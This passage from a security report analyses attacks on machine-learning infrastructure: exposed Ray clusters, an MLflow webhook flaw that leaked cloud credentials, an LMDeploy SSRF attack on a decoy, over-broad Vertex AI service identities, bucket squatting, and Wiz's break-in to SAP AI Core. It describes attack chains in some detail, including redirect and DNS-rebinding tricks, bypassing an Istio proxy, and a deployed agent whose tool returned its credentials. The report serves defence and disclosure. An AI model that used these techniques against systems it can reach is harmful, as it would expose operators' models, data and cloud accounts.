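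VulnCheck then registered this default as a new flaw, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10, but the CVE programme withdrew the entry within a week. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), the programme found no valid vulnerability under the vendor's own security model, and later added that the entry conflicted with the one from 2023. The 2023 entry is still in the catalogue, marked "disputed", with a severity of 9.8.

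The maintainers have since changed the default in stages.

| Ray version | Built-in login |
|---|---|
| Before 2.52 | None |
| 2.52 to 2.58 | Available, but off unless the operator enables it |
| 2.59 and 2.60 | On when a script starts a new cluster on its own machine; a head node started by hand uses it only if a token already exists |
| 2.61 | On for every cluster unless the operator disables it |

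In late November 2026, the newest release on PyPI, the main site for Python packages, was 2.60.1, so token authentication was not yet the default for all clusters. In current releases, Ray shows a warning when an operator starts a head node by hand without a token, but it still starts the cluster without a login. From 2.61, Ray will refuse to start it, which is a much stronger safeguard than a warning that an operator can overlook.

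Older versions will remain in use for some time. In October 2026, pepy.tech's *ray* listed the eight most downloaded releases of the previous quarter. They ranged from 2.53 to 2.58, and all eight leave the login off by default. Downloads include automated software tests and do not measure the number of running clusters, but many operators probably still have to enable the login themselves.

The token's limits partly justify the maintainers' caution. It does not expire, and it crosses the network in plain text unless the operator adds encryption. Everyone shares the same token, so an attacker who copies it from one engineer's laptop can use the whole cluster. Ray's *Security* page therefore still tells operators to isolate the network and treats the token as a second barrier.

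### The missing barrier and the visible signs

In both campaigns, the network restriction around the jobs interface failed. Ray's design made it the only barrier, so one misconfigured firewall rule or listening address could expose the whole cluster. A login requirement would have stopped the attackers' test job even on a cluster with a public address. Narrower permissions would have limited the damage afterwards, for instance if the cluster had held a Hugging Face token that could read models but not replace them.

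An owner could have seen the intrusion in the job history, which contained jobs that no employee had submitted, including some that read the password file or opened a connection to an outsider. In the 2025 campaign, the history would also have shown the same program starting on every machine. An intruder with full control of a cluster may be able to alter these records, so a copy stored elsewhere is more reliable.

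On one machine, Ray's dashboard showed the GPU as idle while 23.9 GB of its memory was in use. An owner could have found the miner by comparing the dashboard with NVIDIA's monitoring tool. Regular connections to a mining service, or downloads from an unfamiliar code repository every 15 minutes, would have been further signs.

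## The MLflow registry: a server made to hand over cloud credentials

The attackers on Ray clusters ran their own programs to search for credentials. In 2026, a flaw in the model registry MLflow let outsiders get credentials without running any code on the server. They could make MLflow request the server's cloud credentials from the metadata service and send them the response.

MLflow is open-source software for managing machine-learning work from the first experiment to the deployed model. It has more than 60 million downloads a month, according to Arghire's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft*.

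### What an MLflow server holds

MLflow records each training run's data set, settings, performance figures, trained model and the other software the model needs, according to the project's introduction, reproduced in CERN's *mlflow 3.10.1*. The registry adds named models with numbered versions. To load a model, a program requests a version from the registry and receives the location of that version's files, which are often in a cloud storage service.

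An MLflow server may hold only pointers to the weights. But it can also work as a proxy, fetching files from storage and passing them on, so that engineers don't need their own storage credentials. MLflow recommends this because it makes access easier to secure and audit. The server's identity then needs permission to read every model it passes on and to write new ones.

Since version 3.15.0, engineers can transfer large files directly between their computers and the storage service, using temporary links that carry their own permission. This reduces the server's load but probably not its permissions, because the server needs access to the files to issue the links.

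Newer versions also include an AI Gateway, which forwards requests to outside model providers and stores the API keys for them.

### A login that the operator has to enable

By default, an MLflow server has no login and accepts connections only from its own machine. Operators who run it in a Docker container or on Kubernetes typically have to open it to other machines, as MLflow's instructions explain. Unless they also enable a login or restrict network access, anyone who can reach the server can use it. MLflow 3.5.0 and later include a filter against attacks that work through a user's browser, but the filter does not check who the caller is.

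Operators can choose usernames and passwords, single sign-on or a plugin of their own. They can also put MLflow behind a password-protected proxy, as described in a guide from the cloud provider Vultr.

MLflow's *Authentication with Username and Password* describes a built-in login that lets an administrator give each user separate rights to each experiment and model. By default, however, every user can read everything, so an attacker with one stolen account can see all the models. The login also doesn't limit the number of attempts.

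For a long time, MLflow came with a default administrator account whose password was in the public documentation. Version 3.16.1 removed this password on September 17, 2026, according to Releasebot's *MLflow Release Notes*. Older servers may still have the old password after an upgrade, because MLflow uses the configured password only when it first creates the account.

In some versions, the login did not cover the whole server. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mlflow package* describes a flaw that let strangers submit jobs and read the results even when the operator had enabled authentication. The security company CrowdSec saw attacks exploiting it from July 20, 2026, and traced them to 129 addresses. A related flaw could let a stranger run code if the operator had enabled jobs and permitted a suitable function. CrowdSec thinks MLflow's access control has not kept pace with its growing set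 of features, and the release notes support this view. Version 3.17.0, from October, fixed at least 13 flaws with their own security advisories. One had let users see model versions without permission to read the model.

### How the server fetched its own credentials

In server-side request forgery, an outsider makes a server send requests to internal addresses. A firewall around the internal systems does not help, because the requests come from a trusted machine. The damage depends largely on whether the outsider can see the replies, and so read whatever the internal system returns. Without them, the outsider may still learn which internal addresses respond, or trigger an action there.

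CVE-2026-64849 was a flaw in MLflow's webhooks. A webhook is a notification that one program sends to another when something happens, such as an engineer registering a new model. The user sets the address, and MLflow's test function sends a sample notification there and displays the reply.

Endor Labs' *MLflow* reproduces the maintainers' account of the flaw, in which several controls were missing or incomplete:

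- On a server without a login, any caller could create a webhook and test it.
- MLflow checked that the webhook's address was public, but a web server at a public address can redirect a request to another address. MLflow followed the redirect without checking the new address, which could be that of the metadata service.
- The test function then returned the content of the reply to the caller. If the metadata service had answered, the reply could contain the temporary credentials of the server's identity.

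Requiring a login would have stopped strangers at the first step. Rapid7 (2026) notes that the flaw does not bypass MLflow's built-in authentication, so an attacker needs a valid account on any server that uses it. Hiding the reply would also have limited the damage, because the attacker could still have sent requests to internal systems but could not have read the credentials.

Some types of redirect instead made MLflow forward the notification to an internal system as a command, without showing the reply. The maintainers warn that an attacker could use this to stop a software container or shut down an application if its management interface accepted such commands from inside the network.

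### What the credentials add

Anyone who can reach an MLflow server without logging in can read and change the registry through its ordinary functions. An attacker who steals cloud credentials from the server can also use them outside MLflow, directly on the company's cloud account.

The access these credentials give depends on the server's identity. If the server proxies model files, its identity can read those files and usually write them too. An attacker could then copy the weights straight from storage, which MLflow's own logs would not show, or replace a file without changing its registry entry. If the operator gave the server a shared or default account, the credentials might also give access to training data and systems unrelated to MLflow. A machine in a company's own data centre may have no metadata service, in which case the flaw exposes only other internal systems.

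Version 3.18.0, released on November 4, 2026, has an opt-in setting that makes MLflow refuse to run code that comes with a model, which limits the harm a replaced file can do.

### Three attempts at the same check

The maintainers had already dealt with this problem once. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-2393* (2026) describes an earlier flaw in which MLflow did not check webhook addresses at all. The entry lists versions before 3.9.0 as affected, but the maintainers say 3.10.0 introduced the check.

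The check in 3.10.0 required an HTTPS URL, looked up the IP address of the webhook's host name, and rejected it if it belonged to a private network. This stopped anyone who simply entered the address of the metadata service, but MLflow didn't make sure that it then connected to the address it had checked. A redirect could send the request to a different address, or the host name's owner could change its IP address between the check and the connection, a method called DNS rebinding.

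Version 3.15.0 moved the check to the connection itself. After connecting but before sending any data, MLflow now checks the address of the machine on the other end and closes the connection if the address is not public. A redirect opens a new connection, so MLflow checks its destination as well. This is a much better design than a longer list of forbidden addresses, because the check applies however the request got there.

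The check still missed some of the ways that IPv6, the newer internet addressing system, can write an older IPv4 address inside a longer one. Researchers filed four reports of this, and version 3.16.0 fixed it on September 4. The maintainers advise anyone on a network that uses such addresses to install at least that version.

Red Hat's *MLflow* (2026) describes a second flaw of this kind, CVE-2026-71211, in the AI Gateway, which lacked the check. Users could enter any address for a model provider, and the gateway would send requests there and return the full reply. Any logged-in user could do this, even one with read-only rights, so requiring a login gave less protection than it did against the webhook flaw. Version 3.17.0 added a check on these addresses in October.

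### The attacks of August 2026

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 12 | A researcher reports the webhook flaw privately to the maintainers |
| June 26 | A second researcher finds it independently and reports it on MLflow's public issue list |
| August 2 | Disclosure of the flaw, according to Cyber Daily |
| August 17 | Publication of the CVE entry; attacks begin within hours |
| August 19 | The US agency CISA adds it to its list of exploited flaws |
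| August 25 | Rapid7 adds it to its vulnerability database |
| September 2 | Deadline for US federal agencies |

MITRE's *MLflow* (2026), the official CVE entry, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. It lists version 3.15.0 as the fix, which was already available when the entry appeared. In an assessment attached to the entry, CISA says that attackers are exploiting the flaw and can automate the exploitation. The catalogue's text, which stack.watch (2026) reproduces, refers federal agencies to CISA's requirements for forensic triage.

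The report of attacks within hours comes from watchTowr, which sells software for finding exposed systems. The company told Arghire that attackers were using the flaw on cloud-hosted servers to reach metadata services and extract credentials. Cyber Daily's *Patch now! Hackers targeting critical vulnerability in AI engineering platform MLflow* (2026) gives the same timing and dates the flaw's disclosure to August 2.

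CISA's listing supports watchTowr's account that attackers were exploiting the flaw, so there is good evidence that they tried to obtain credentials. Neither source shows how many servers exposed credentials or what anyone did with them. watchTowr named no victim and did not report that attackers had used the credentials to copy or replace a model, though that is a plausible next step.

The phrase "within hours" also depends on when you start counting. The flaw had been on a public issue list for 52 days when the CVE entry appeared. Someone may have exploited it unnoticed during those weeks, since security companies usually start looking for attacks on a flaw once it is widely known.

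### LMDeploy, a model server with the same kind of flaw

LMDeploy, a model server developed at Shanghai AI Laboratory, had a similar flaw in April 2026. Shortly after the disclosure, the security company Sysdig put a decoy with a vulnerable version online. Sysdig's detailed report, *CVE-2026-33626* (2026), records the first attack 12 hours and 31 minutes after the advisory appeared on GitHub's main list.

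LMDeploy can run models that describe pictures. A user's request may include the web address of a picture for the server to download. Versions before 0.12.3 did not check this address, so a user could direct the server to any internal system. Unlike MLflow's webhooks, this function is part of the prediction interface, which customers must be able to reach, so closing the management interface would not have removed the flaw.

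The attacker sent ten requests in eight minutes. In the first, the attacker tried to get the credentials of the server's role from Amazon's metadata service. The attacker used others to look for a database and a cache on the same machine, and one to test whether the server could contact an outside address. The attacker also read the server's description of its functions and tried one that disconnects machines working together on a model. In the affected versions, functions of this type required no login by default.

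Sysdig warns that servers of this kind often have broad rights to stored models and training data, and that a single successful request to the metadata service could compromise the whole cloud account. This probably oversimplifies the risk from LMDeploy, because the server treated whatever it downloaded as a picture for the model, and Sysdig does not show that the text of a credential would have reached the attacker. MLflow's flaw is more dangerous because MLflow returned the text directly. This fits the official ratings, as OSV's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) gives the LMDeploy flaw a severity of 7.5.

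No exploit code was public at the time. The advisory named the affected file and the missing check, and Sysdig thinks this was enough for the attacker to work from. Sysdig adds that a language model could turn such an advisory into a working attack. That is quite likely true, but nothing in the recorded session shows that this attacker used a language model.

The figure of 12 and a half hours comes from one observation on one decoy, and it also depends on the starting point. LMDeploy's developers had published the advisory on their project page on April 18, about three and a half days before the attack. Sysdig does not count from that date because people who do not follow the project were unlikely to have found the page. Even counting from April 18, an operator who installs updates once a month would most likely have been too late.

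### Consequences for patching

Sysdig concludes that monthly updates and scans are not enough for such systems, and both cases support this for servers that outsiders can reach. CISA's deadline for MLflow was short by ordinary standards but expired more than two weeks after the first attacks. An operator who can't install a fix on the day of disclosure is better off removing the server from the public network until the fix is in place. For LMDeploy, Sysdig suggests removing image URLs from requests before they reach the server, or switching off the models that use images.

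Operators can patch that quickly only if they hear of the flaw in time, and the usual channels were slow. MLflow's highlights announcement for version 3.15.0 covers new features but not the security fix. CISA added the MLflow flaw to its catalogue two days after the attacks started, and the LMDeploy flaw was not there when Sysdig published its report. Operators get earlier warning by following the projects' own security advisories, but to do so they need a list of the AI software in use. Many companies lack one because teams often install model servers outside the normal security review.

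No operator can rely on winning this race, so the settings made beforehand matter more. Amazon's metadata service has a newer mode, IMDSv2, which requires a program to first obtain a session token with a special type of request. A server that only downloads a picture cannot send such a request, and Sysdig considers enforcing IMDSv2 the most worthwhile single measure against this class of flaw. It should also have protected MLflow servers, because the redirects did not let an attacker send that type of request either.

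Egress limits would have worked less consistently across the two servers. An attacker who used a redirect on MLflow needed the server to contact an outside machine first, so a rule allowing connections only to known addresses would have stopped the attack at that step. On LMDeploy, the attacker could name the internal address directly, and a rule at the network edge does not affect a request that never leaves the network.

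Installing the fix does not cancel credentials that an attacker has already copied. Sysdig therefore advises operators to replace the credentials of any publicly reachable LMDeploy server that ran a vulnerable version, even if they have found no signs of an attack. watchTowr gives milder advice for MLflow, telling operators to review their logs and check whether credentials may have been exposed. Given how soon the attacks began, replacing credentials is the safer choice for any MLflow server that was both unpatched and publicly reachable without a login at any time after August 17.

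## Google Vertex AI: service identities that could read other models

The operator of an MLflow server chooses its service identity, but on a managed platform the provider makes much of that choice. Vertex AI, which Google's current documentation calls Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, is Google Cloud's platform for training, storing and serving models. Google runs the servers, which prevents some of the mistakes behind the open Ollama and Ray servers. In 2023, for example, TorchServe, a model server for PyTorch models, turned out to have flaws that let anyone with access to its management interface run code. According to Google Cloud's *Security bulletins*, the flaws did not affect models deployed on Vertex AI, because the platform does not expose that interface.

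The weak point on Vertex AI was the service identities that Google manages. In studies from 2024 to 2026, researchers ran code on the platform, obtained the credentials of these identities, and used them to read models and data that their code did not need.

### Projects and identities on the platform

Google Cloud groups resources into projects, each with its own permissions. A customer's storage and model registry are in the customer's project. Training jobs and model servers run in tenant projects, which Google owns and creates for that customer's project. In 2024, Unit 42 traced a tuned model through these projects. Google ran the tuning and the customer's training code in two tenant projects, saved the finished model to the registry in the customer's project, and ran the model server in a third tenant project.

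Jobs in tenant projects need data from the customer's project, so Google creates service identities, called service agents, with permissions in that project. Deployed models use a different account, which Google also manages but does not count as a service agent.

| Identity | What uses it by default | Access that the work requires |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Platform Service Agent | The platform itself, for example to fetch an uploaded model | The files of that model |
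| Custom Code Service Agent | Training jobs with the customer's own code, and Ray clusters | The training data and the place where the job saves its results |
| Reasoning Engine Service Agent | AI agents that the customer deploys | The agent's own files and conversations |
| Prediction account | Deployed models | The files of the model it serves |

Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM* explains that a job or model server acts under its own identity, not that of the employee who started it. This is practical for work that runs for days, but an employee with few rights can gain the job's wider rights by putting code into it. Security researchers call this a confused deputy attack. According to the same page, a service agent can have the right to read all stored files in the project and all data in BigQuery, Google's database service for large tables.

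### A training job that could open all storage

Unit 42's study of November 2024 describes two weaknesses, and SC Media reported at the time that Google had fixed both.

One of them required only the permission to create a custom training job. Such a job runs whatever software image its creator supplies, and the researchers supplied one that gave them remote access to the machine. From there they requested credentials from the metadata service and received those of the Custom Code Service Agent. This identity could list every service account in the customer's project, read all BigQuery tables, create storage buckets (where Google Cloud keeps files), and read, change or delete any of them.

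Like a Ray cluster, a training job is meant to run the code users submit. The failure was that the job's identity could open every bucket in the project, although the job needed only its own data and a place for its results. An employee or intruder with this one permission could have read other teams' data sets and any model files in storage. With write access, they could also have altered the data for the next training run. Unit 42 reports that it could read and export data, but it did not describe a test of tampering.

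The machine's start-up information also pointed to Google's internal image repositories. The researchers downloaded images from them that their original account could not open, but they could not determine how far this access went.

### A deployed model that copied the others

The other weakness could have let in an attacker with no account in the customer's project. In Unit 42's scenario, the attacker publishes a malicious model on a public site, and a data scientist imports and deploys it.

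To test this, the researchers exported a harmless model from the registry. The export included a configuration file naming the software image that serves the model. They replaced this image with their own, re-imported the model and deployed it to an inference endpoint. Their code then ran in the tenant project under the prediction account.

The account had read-only access, so the researchers failed when they tried to create, change or delete anything or run commands in other containers. They could still see three Kubernetes clusters, including the images of models that other teams had deployed from the same customer project. They used the account's token to download those images and saved them as files they could move elsewhere.

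The tenant project also had storage buckets containing the files of all deployed models, which the researchers could copy. They confirmed which model each bucket belonged to by comparing ID numbers in the bucket paths with the customer's registry. Some buckets held the adapters of tuned language models. Google did not let customers export these models, and the export function in its web console was greyed out.

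Unit 42 calls this "model-to-model" infection, which is somewhat misleading because the malicious model could copy the other models but had no permission to change them.

### Why read-only rights were enough

Read-only rights are a weak safeguard for a private model, whose value lies largely in nobody else having a copy.

The prediction account had to read the model it served, but its rights covered every deployment in the tenant project. Restricting it to that model's files would have given an intruder much less access without affecting the server's work. The study reports no access to other customers' models. The missing boundary was between deployments belonging to the same customer.

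The researchers also combined several harmless-looking rights. The account could fetch the credentials for connecting to each cluster, and Kubernetes accepted the account because Google had linked its cloud permissions to those in Kubernetes. The researchers could then list the running software and learn the exact name and version of each image, which they needed to download it.

Disabling export did not protect the adapter files. The platform still had to store them where a model server could load them, and the prediction account could read that storage directly.

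The loss from a stolen adapter is harder to judge. An adapter works only with the base model it was trained for, so a thief without that model's weights may not be able to use it. Unit 42 showed that it could copy adapters but did not show that it could run them. The ordinary models were more exposed because the researchers obtained both them and the images that serve them.

### Agents and Ray clusters in 2026

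An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next and calls tools to do it. Developers can write their own tools for the agents they deploy on Vertex AI. In *Double Agents*, published in March 2026, Unit 42 researchers deployed an agent with a tool that requested credentials from the metadata service. When they sent the agent a question, its answer contained the credentials of the Reasoning Engine Service Agent.

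The researchers could use these credentials to read every storage bucket in the customer's project, including any model files stored there, even those unrelated to the agent. They could also download restricted images containing Google's code for running agents, and list others they had not known existed.

The token's scope, which limits the Google services it can be used with, included Gmail, Calendar and Drive. The researchers could not use it to open a company's mail because the identity had no permissions there by default. But customers could not narrow the scope, so it would not have blocked access if someone later carelessly granted the identity those permissions.

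Unit 42 deployed the malicious agent itself, so an attacker would need permission to deploy agents or would have to persuade someone else to deploy one. In *Double Agent*, a separate study for the security company XM Cyber, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) needed less access because they changed an existing agent. This required permission to update agents but not to use the project's storage, because the platform accepted new code from a public bucket in any account. The service agent's rights then let them read chat sessions, the agents' stored memories and the files in storage.

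Their other finding concerns Ray clusters that Google runs for customers. An employee with the Viewer role for Vertex AI, which is meant to be read-only, could open the cluster's page in Google's console and follow a link to an interactive session with root privileges on the head node. From there, the employee could get the Custom Code Service Agent's credentials and use them to read and write storage buckets and BigQuery data. The token's scope blocked some actions, such as using the agent's rights over other service accounts.

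Unit 42 had reached this same service agent through a training job in 2024. Google fixed that specific problem but apparently left in place the broad permissions that had made the training job dangerous. More than a year later, the agent could still read and write the customer's storage.

### A storage bucket with a guessable name

In these cases, the attacker needed either some access to the customer's project or someone inside who would deploy the attacker's code. Hadad, a researcher at Unit 42, found a way to use an unrelated Google Cloud project to attack a model upload.

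Many developers upload models from their own machines with Google's software development kit (SDK) for Python. The SDK first copies the model to a staging bucket, and the platform's service agent collects it from there. If the developer did not name a bucket, the affected versions built a name from the project's ID and the region. They then checked whether a bucket with that name existed, but not who owned it.

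No two buckets in Google Cloud can have the same name. An attacker who knew a project's ID, which is often public, could therefore create the expected bucket first and open it to all Google Cloud accounts. The toolkit would find the bucket and upload the model to it without a warning. Researchers call this bucket squatting.

To replace the model, the attacker had to act before the service agent collected it. Hadad used a small program that Google Cloud starts automatically when a file arrives in the bucket, and recorded these times:

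| Seconds after the upload | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The victim's toolkit finishes uploading the model |
| 0.8 | The attacker's program detects the file |
| 1.4 | The program replaces it with a malicious one |
| 2.5 | Google's service agent collects the replacement |

The victim would then register and deploy the model as usual. The model's format can contain code, so the attacker's code ran when the server loaded the model.

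The attacker had to win this race to replace the model but not to steal it, because the victim had already sent the original to the attacker's bucket.

The times come from a test with a 601-byte file. Real models can be millions of times larger, and Hadad does not show whether the service agent collects them as quickly. If collection takes longer to begin for a larger model, the attacker might have more time.

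The attack also required that the developer use the default bucket name and that the project not already have its own bucket with that name in the region. New projects usually met the second condition, as did older ones using Vertex AI in a region for the first time. The standard upload procedure would have looked normal to those customers.

Google had already published a bulletin in February 2026 about guessable bucket names in Vertex AI Experiments, which records training runs. That weakness could also let attackers steal or replace models. Version 1.133.0 of the toolkit fixed it there, but Hadad found the same weakness in model uploads in versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0. He used a language model to search the toolkit's code for cloud resources whose names depend on the user's project. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-1727* (2026) records a third case in Agentspace, another Google service. Google evidently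 fixed the functions that people reported without finding everywhere else its software generated bucket names.

### What the serving container's credentials could reach

Hadad's code requested the model server's credentials from the metadata service and sent them to an address outside Google Cloud. The credentials belonged to an account named custom-online-prediction, the same name as the account Unit 42 had used to copy models in 2024. The token had the broadest scope Google Cloud offers.

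The account could read the storage buckets of other deployments in the same tenant project. In the test environment, these contained a complete model with its trained weights. The account could also list the names of all BigQuery data sets and tables in the customer's own project and see which accounts had access to them. Even without reading the data, an intruder can use this information to work out which data is valuable and which account to attack next.

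An attacker using the account could find cluster names, the addresses of Google's internal images and which other models were running in the tenant project's logs. An attacker who began with only a project ID could therefore have stolen models the victim had deployed long before, including ones that never passed through the attacker's bucket.

Google fixed the model-theft vulnerability that Unit 42 reported in 2024, but in early 2026 an account with the same name could read other deployments' models. Hadad's report does not explain why. The 2024 fix may have closed only one path, or a later change may have restored that access.

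Google Cloud's documentation describes an account with much narrower permissions. It says that the account can read the files that the platform provides for the model by default, and that customers should not rely on it having any other permissions. This advice makes sense for a developer whose program might stop working if Google removed a permission. But a security team could easily misread it as a promise that the account has no other permissions, when the tests showed that it does.

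### Google's fixes

Hadad reported the upload flaw on March 5, 2026, and Google gave it the highest severity within five days. Version 1.144.0 of the toolkit, released on March 31, added a random part to the bucket's name so that an attacker could no longer predict it. Version 1.148.0, released on April 15, checks that the bucket belongs to the customer. This check addresses the underlying mistake, which was to treat a bucket's name as proof of who controls it.

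The flaw was in software on customers' machines, so Google could not fix it for everyone at once. The Hacker News (2026) advises customers to check the version wherever the toolkit runs, including notebooks, automated build jobs and training pipelines. Developers can also name a staging bucket their company controls instead of using the default.

Companies that look for outdated software by CVE number may miss this vulnerability. The Hacker News found no CVE entry for it in June, and at the end of October Google Cloud's list of security bulletins for the platform mentioned neither the vulnerability nor the findings about service agents.

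The reports about agents led to fewer technical changes. After Unit 42's study, Google revised its documentation to describe which identities the platform uses and changed the deployment procedure, so the researchers' original method may no longer work. Google also told Unit 42 that the service agent cannot alter the images it uses in production. If the agent could, an intruder might have been able to plant code in the software that other customers' agents run on.

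Google told Shparaga and Hasson that the behaviour they found was "working as intended", though it passed their report to its product team. This view has some merit for updating agents, because anyone allowed to change an agent's code can use that agent's rights. It is much less convincing for Ray clusters, because an administrator who gives someone a role called Viewer would not expect that person to get root access to a machine and write access to the project's data.

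### Identities with narrower rights

Customers can avoid the broad defaults by creating their own service identity, attaching it to a training job or deployed model, and giving it access only to the data the work requires. Google Cloud recommends this for customers who want to give jobs fewer or different permissions. For a deployed model, this is the only way to change the permissions of the serving code, because customers cannot edit the default prediction account.

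Such an identity should have prevented much of the damage in both studies of deployed models. The malicious code would have received credentials for one model's files instead of an account that could read every deployment. Neither study tested this, however, and the arrangement has limits:

- The platform still uses its default account to download software images.
- Batch inference, which processes many inputs in one job, still uses the service agent to reach storage and BigQuery.
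- A project can have at most 20 such identities per region for each service, so a company with many models may have to share identities or spread the models over several projects.
- To use the identity for predictions, the customer has to let the platform's main service agent administer it.

Google now recommends giving each agent its own identity. According to Google Cloud's *Set up the environment*, an agent with its own identity can initially write logs, call models and use its own sessions, memories and test environments, but has no general right to read the project's storage. Agents still use the shared service agent by default, so developers get the safer method only if they know about it and select it.

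The new identity also makes a stolen token much less useful. Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* explains that Google ties the token to a certificate in the agent's runtime environment, and that its services reject the token if it arrives from anywhere else. This would have stopped an attacker from using the copied credentials on another computer. It presumably does not stop malicious code inside the agent from using them there, so the agent still needs narrow permissions. Developers can switch the protection off, but Google strongly discourages this.

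Blocking outbound traffic helps but cannot replace narrow permissions. Google Cloud's *Managing access for deployed agents* describes a network perimeter that cuts agents off from the public internet while leaving Google's own services available. A similar block around a model server would have kept Hadad's code from sending its credentials to an outside address, but it would not have stopped Unit 42's agent from revealing credentials in its ordinary answer.

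Separate projects also help because service agents receive their rights project by project. A training job in a test project cannot use that project's service agent to open production storage unless someone has granted the agent access there. Unit 42 advises companies to keep test and production environments apart, check every model before deployment, and let very few people deploy models in a project that holds sensitive ones. By default, Google also lets every authorised user in a project change or delete models that others have registered there, which is another reason to separate projects.

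### Whether anyone has used these weaknesses

All of these findings come from researchers' demonstrations. Unit 42 worked in its own test environments, and Shparaga and Hasson describe a proof of concept. The Hacker News reports that Unit 42 saw no attacks using the upload flaw, and the studies of service agents name no victims. OpenCVE's entry on the guessable names in Agentspace includes a February 2026 assessment that lists exploitation as "none".

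This is reassuring but not conclusive, because Google owns the tenant project and the customer's own logs may not show models being copied inside it. Google is better placed to look for earlier abuse, but the published accounts do not mention such a search.

Criminals steal cloud credentials for LLMjacking. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes attacks that left victims with fraudulent bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars, but these attacks are not evidence that anyone has exploited the weaknesses in Vertex AI.

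Customers can partly check for themselves whether the upload flaw affected them. A company that uploaded models with a version older than 1.144.0, without naming a bucket, can look for the default staging bucket in its project. If the bucket exists but belongs to someone else, the company should assume that a stranger has copied every model it uploaded that way, and replace any still in use.

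## SAP AI Core and open container registries: reading and replacing stored models

On SAP AI Core, researchers at Wiz crossed the boundary between customers, whereas researchers on Vertex AI mostly reached the models and data of the customer whose project they had entered. The Wiz researchers started with an ordinary customer account and gained administrator rights over the cluster that ran the service, as well as write access to the registries that stored SAP's software images. The security company Trend Micro later found thousands of container registries open to anyone on the internet.

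### How a training job led to SAP's whole cluster

AI Core is a cloud service for training and running models from SAP, a business software company. It runs many customers' code on shared machines that SAP manages. It holds access keys to customers' own databases and cloud storage so that it can connect to them. Wiz's *SAPwned*, published in July 2024, describes how the researchers got from a training job to those keys.

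They created a project and submitted a job, and SAP's platform ran the code in it as it would for any customer. No control failed at this point, but SAP had to design everything around the job assuming the code might be hostile.

SAP restricted the job's network access with Istio, open-source software that controls traffic between programs in a Kubernetes cluster. A small proxy ran beside the job and blocked nearly all connections to the internal network. SAP also checked each job's settings before starting it and rejected dangerous ones, such as running as root. The check missed two settings:

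- One let the job see the proxy's processes, where the researchers found an access token for Istio's central server.
- The other let the job run under any user ID except root. The researchers chose the proxy's own ID, and because Istio exempts the proxy from its traffic rules, the job could then connect to the internal network freely.

A short list of permitted settings would probably have been safer than a list of forbidden ones, but the larger mistake was relying on the proxy at all. Istio's *Security Best Practices* warns that there is "minimal security boundary" between an application and the proxy beside it, and that the application may be able to bypass or replace the proxy. It recommends adding Kubernetes network policies and sending outbound traffic through a separate gateway, so that connections that bypass the proxy still fail. Istio guarantees only that a program cannot bypass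 another program's proxy, but this means that proxies with strict rules in front of SAP's internal services could have stopped the researchers even after they had bypassed their own.

SAP treated the internal network as trusted, and several services on it required no login.

| Internal service | What the researchers could get from it | What should have stopped them |
|---|---|---|
| Loki, which collects logs | Amazon storage keys, and with them logs from AI Core and from customers' jobs | A proxy in front of Loki that requires a login |
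| Six shared file systems | Customers' code and training data, in folders sorted by customer ID | A login, and separate storage for each customer |
| Tiller, which installs software on the cluster (read access) | Credentials to read and change SAP's internal container registry and its store of software builds | A login, and credentials that can only read |
| Tiller (write access) | Administrator rights over the cluster | A login, and narrow permissions for Tiller itself |

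These openings came largely from default settings. Grafana's *Manage authentication* says that Loki has no built-in login and that operators must put an authenticating proxy in front of it. The file systems ran on an Amazon service that, according to SC Magazine, lets anyone with network access view and edit files by default.

The most damaging exposure was Tiller, the server part of version 2 of Helm, a tool for installing software packages on Kubernetes. Tiller carries out every request with its own permissions, regardless of who sent it. Helm's security guide says that in a default installation any process in the cluster can use Tiller without authentication. The guide describes this as acceptable on a developer's own machine but strongly recommends securing Tiller on shared clusters. The researchers used Tiller to install a package they had written, which started a container with full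 rights over the cluster.

SAP should not have been running Tiller in 2024, because Helm ended all releases of version 2, including security patches, after November 13, 2020. Version 3 has no server component that an intruder could call. Code Engineered's *Please Stop Using Helm v2 With Tiller*, a reaction to the SAP study, found that people were still downloading Tiller tens of thousands of times a week, so SAP was evidently not the only company running it.

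With administrator access to the cluster, the researchers could read the secrets customers had stored there. They tested this on their own account and found its keys for Amazon's cloud, SAP's HANA database and the image store Docker Hub, all in plain text. An intruder could have used other customers' keys to enter their cloud accounts, outside SAP's service. If SAP had given each job temporary credentials instead of storing permanent keys, an intruder could have collected much less.

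The same search turned up an SAP key to Google's container registry, and Wiz confirmed that it allowed reading and writing. The researchers now had write access to three stores of SAP's images and builds. A cluster that only runs images does not need to change them, so read-only keys would have prevented tampering by this route. Wiz does not report altering any image.

### SAP's response

Wiz reported its findings on January 25, 2024, and SAP replied two days later. On February 16, SAP fixed the first vulnerability and replaced the relevant secrets. On February 28, Wiz reported that it had bypassed this fix with two new vulnerabilities. SAP completed its fixes on May 15, and Wiz published the study on July 17.

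SAP made all the repairs on its own servers, so Onapsis' *Vulnerabilities Affecting SAP AI Services* told customers that they had nothing to change. Customers also could not have closed these gaps themselves.

According to Wiz, "No customer data was compromised", and Infosecurity Magazine's *SAP AI Core Flaws Expose Sensitive Customer Data and Keys* reported that SAP confirmed this. The researchers listed files belonging to other customers, so the data was exposed, and the statement presumably means that nobody misused it. There is no evidence of theft, but Wiz does not explain how SAP ruled out an earlier intruder, who would have needed only a customer account to start the same attack chain.

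### Hugging Face and Replicate

Wiz had already found similar weaknesses in two other platforms. Hugging Face lets visitors try user-uploaded models on its website, and loads those models on its own servers to do so. Wiz uploaded a private copy of the language model GPT-2 with a pickle file that ran the researchers' code when the server loaded it. Hugging Face scanned pickle files and labelled dangerous ones, but still let users run them.

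The code ran in a container on Amazon's Kubernetes service. From there, the researchers could reach the underlying machine's metadata service and obtain the machine's identity in the cluster. They could use this identity to read secrets and move to other parts of the cluster, and Wiz concluded that its researchers could have reached other customers' private models. Wiz recommended Amazon's IMDSv2 with a hop limit, which stops the metadata service's replies from making the extra network hop to a container.

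The researchers also examined Spaces, where Hugging Face hosts customers' applications. Finished applications ran in a restrictive environment, but Hugging Face first had to build each one into an image, and the customer's instructions could run code during the build too. The build environment was connected to an internal container registry that served many customers, and the researchers could read and overwrite every image in it. Testing only running applications would have missed this weakness.

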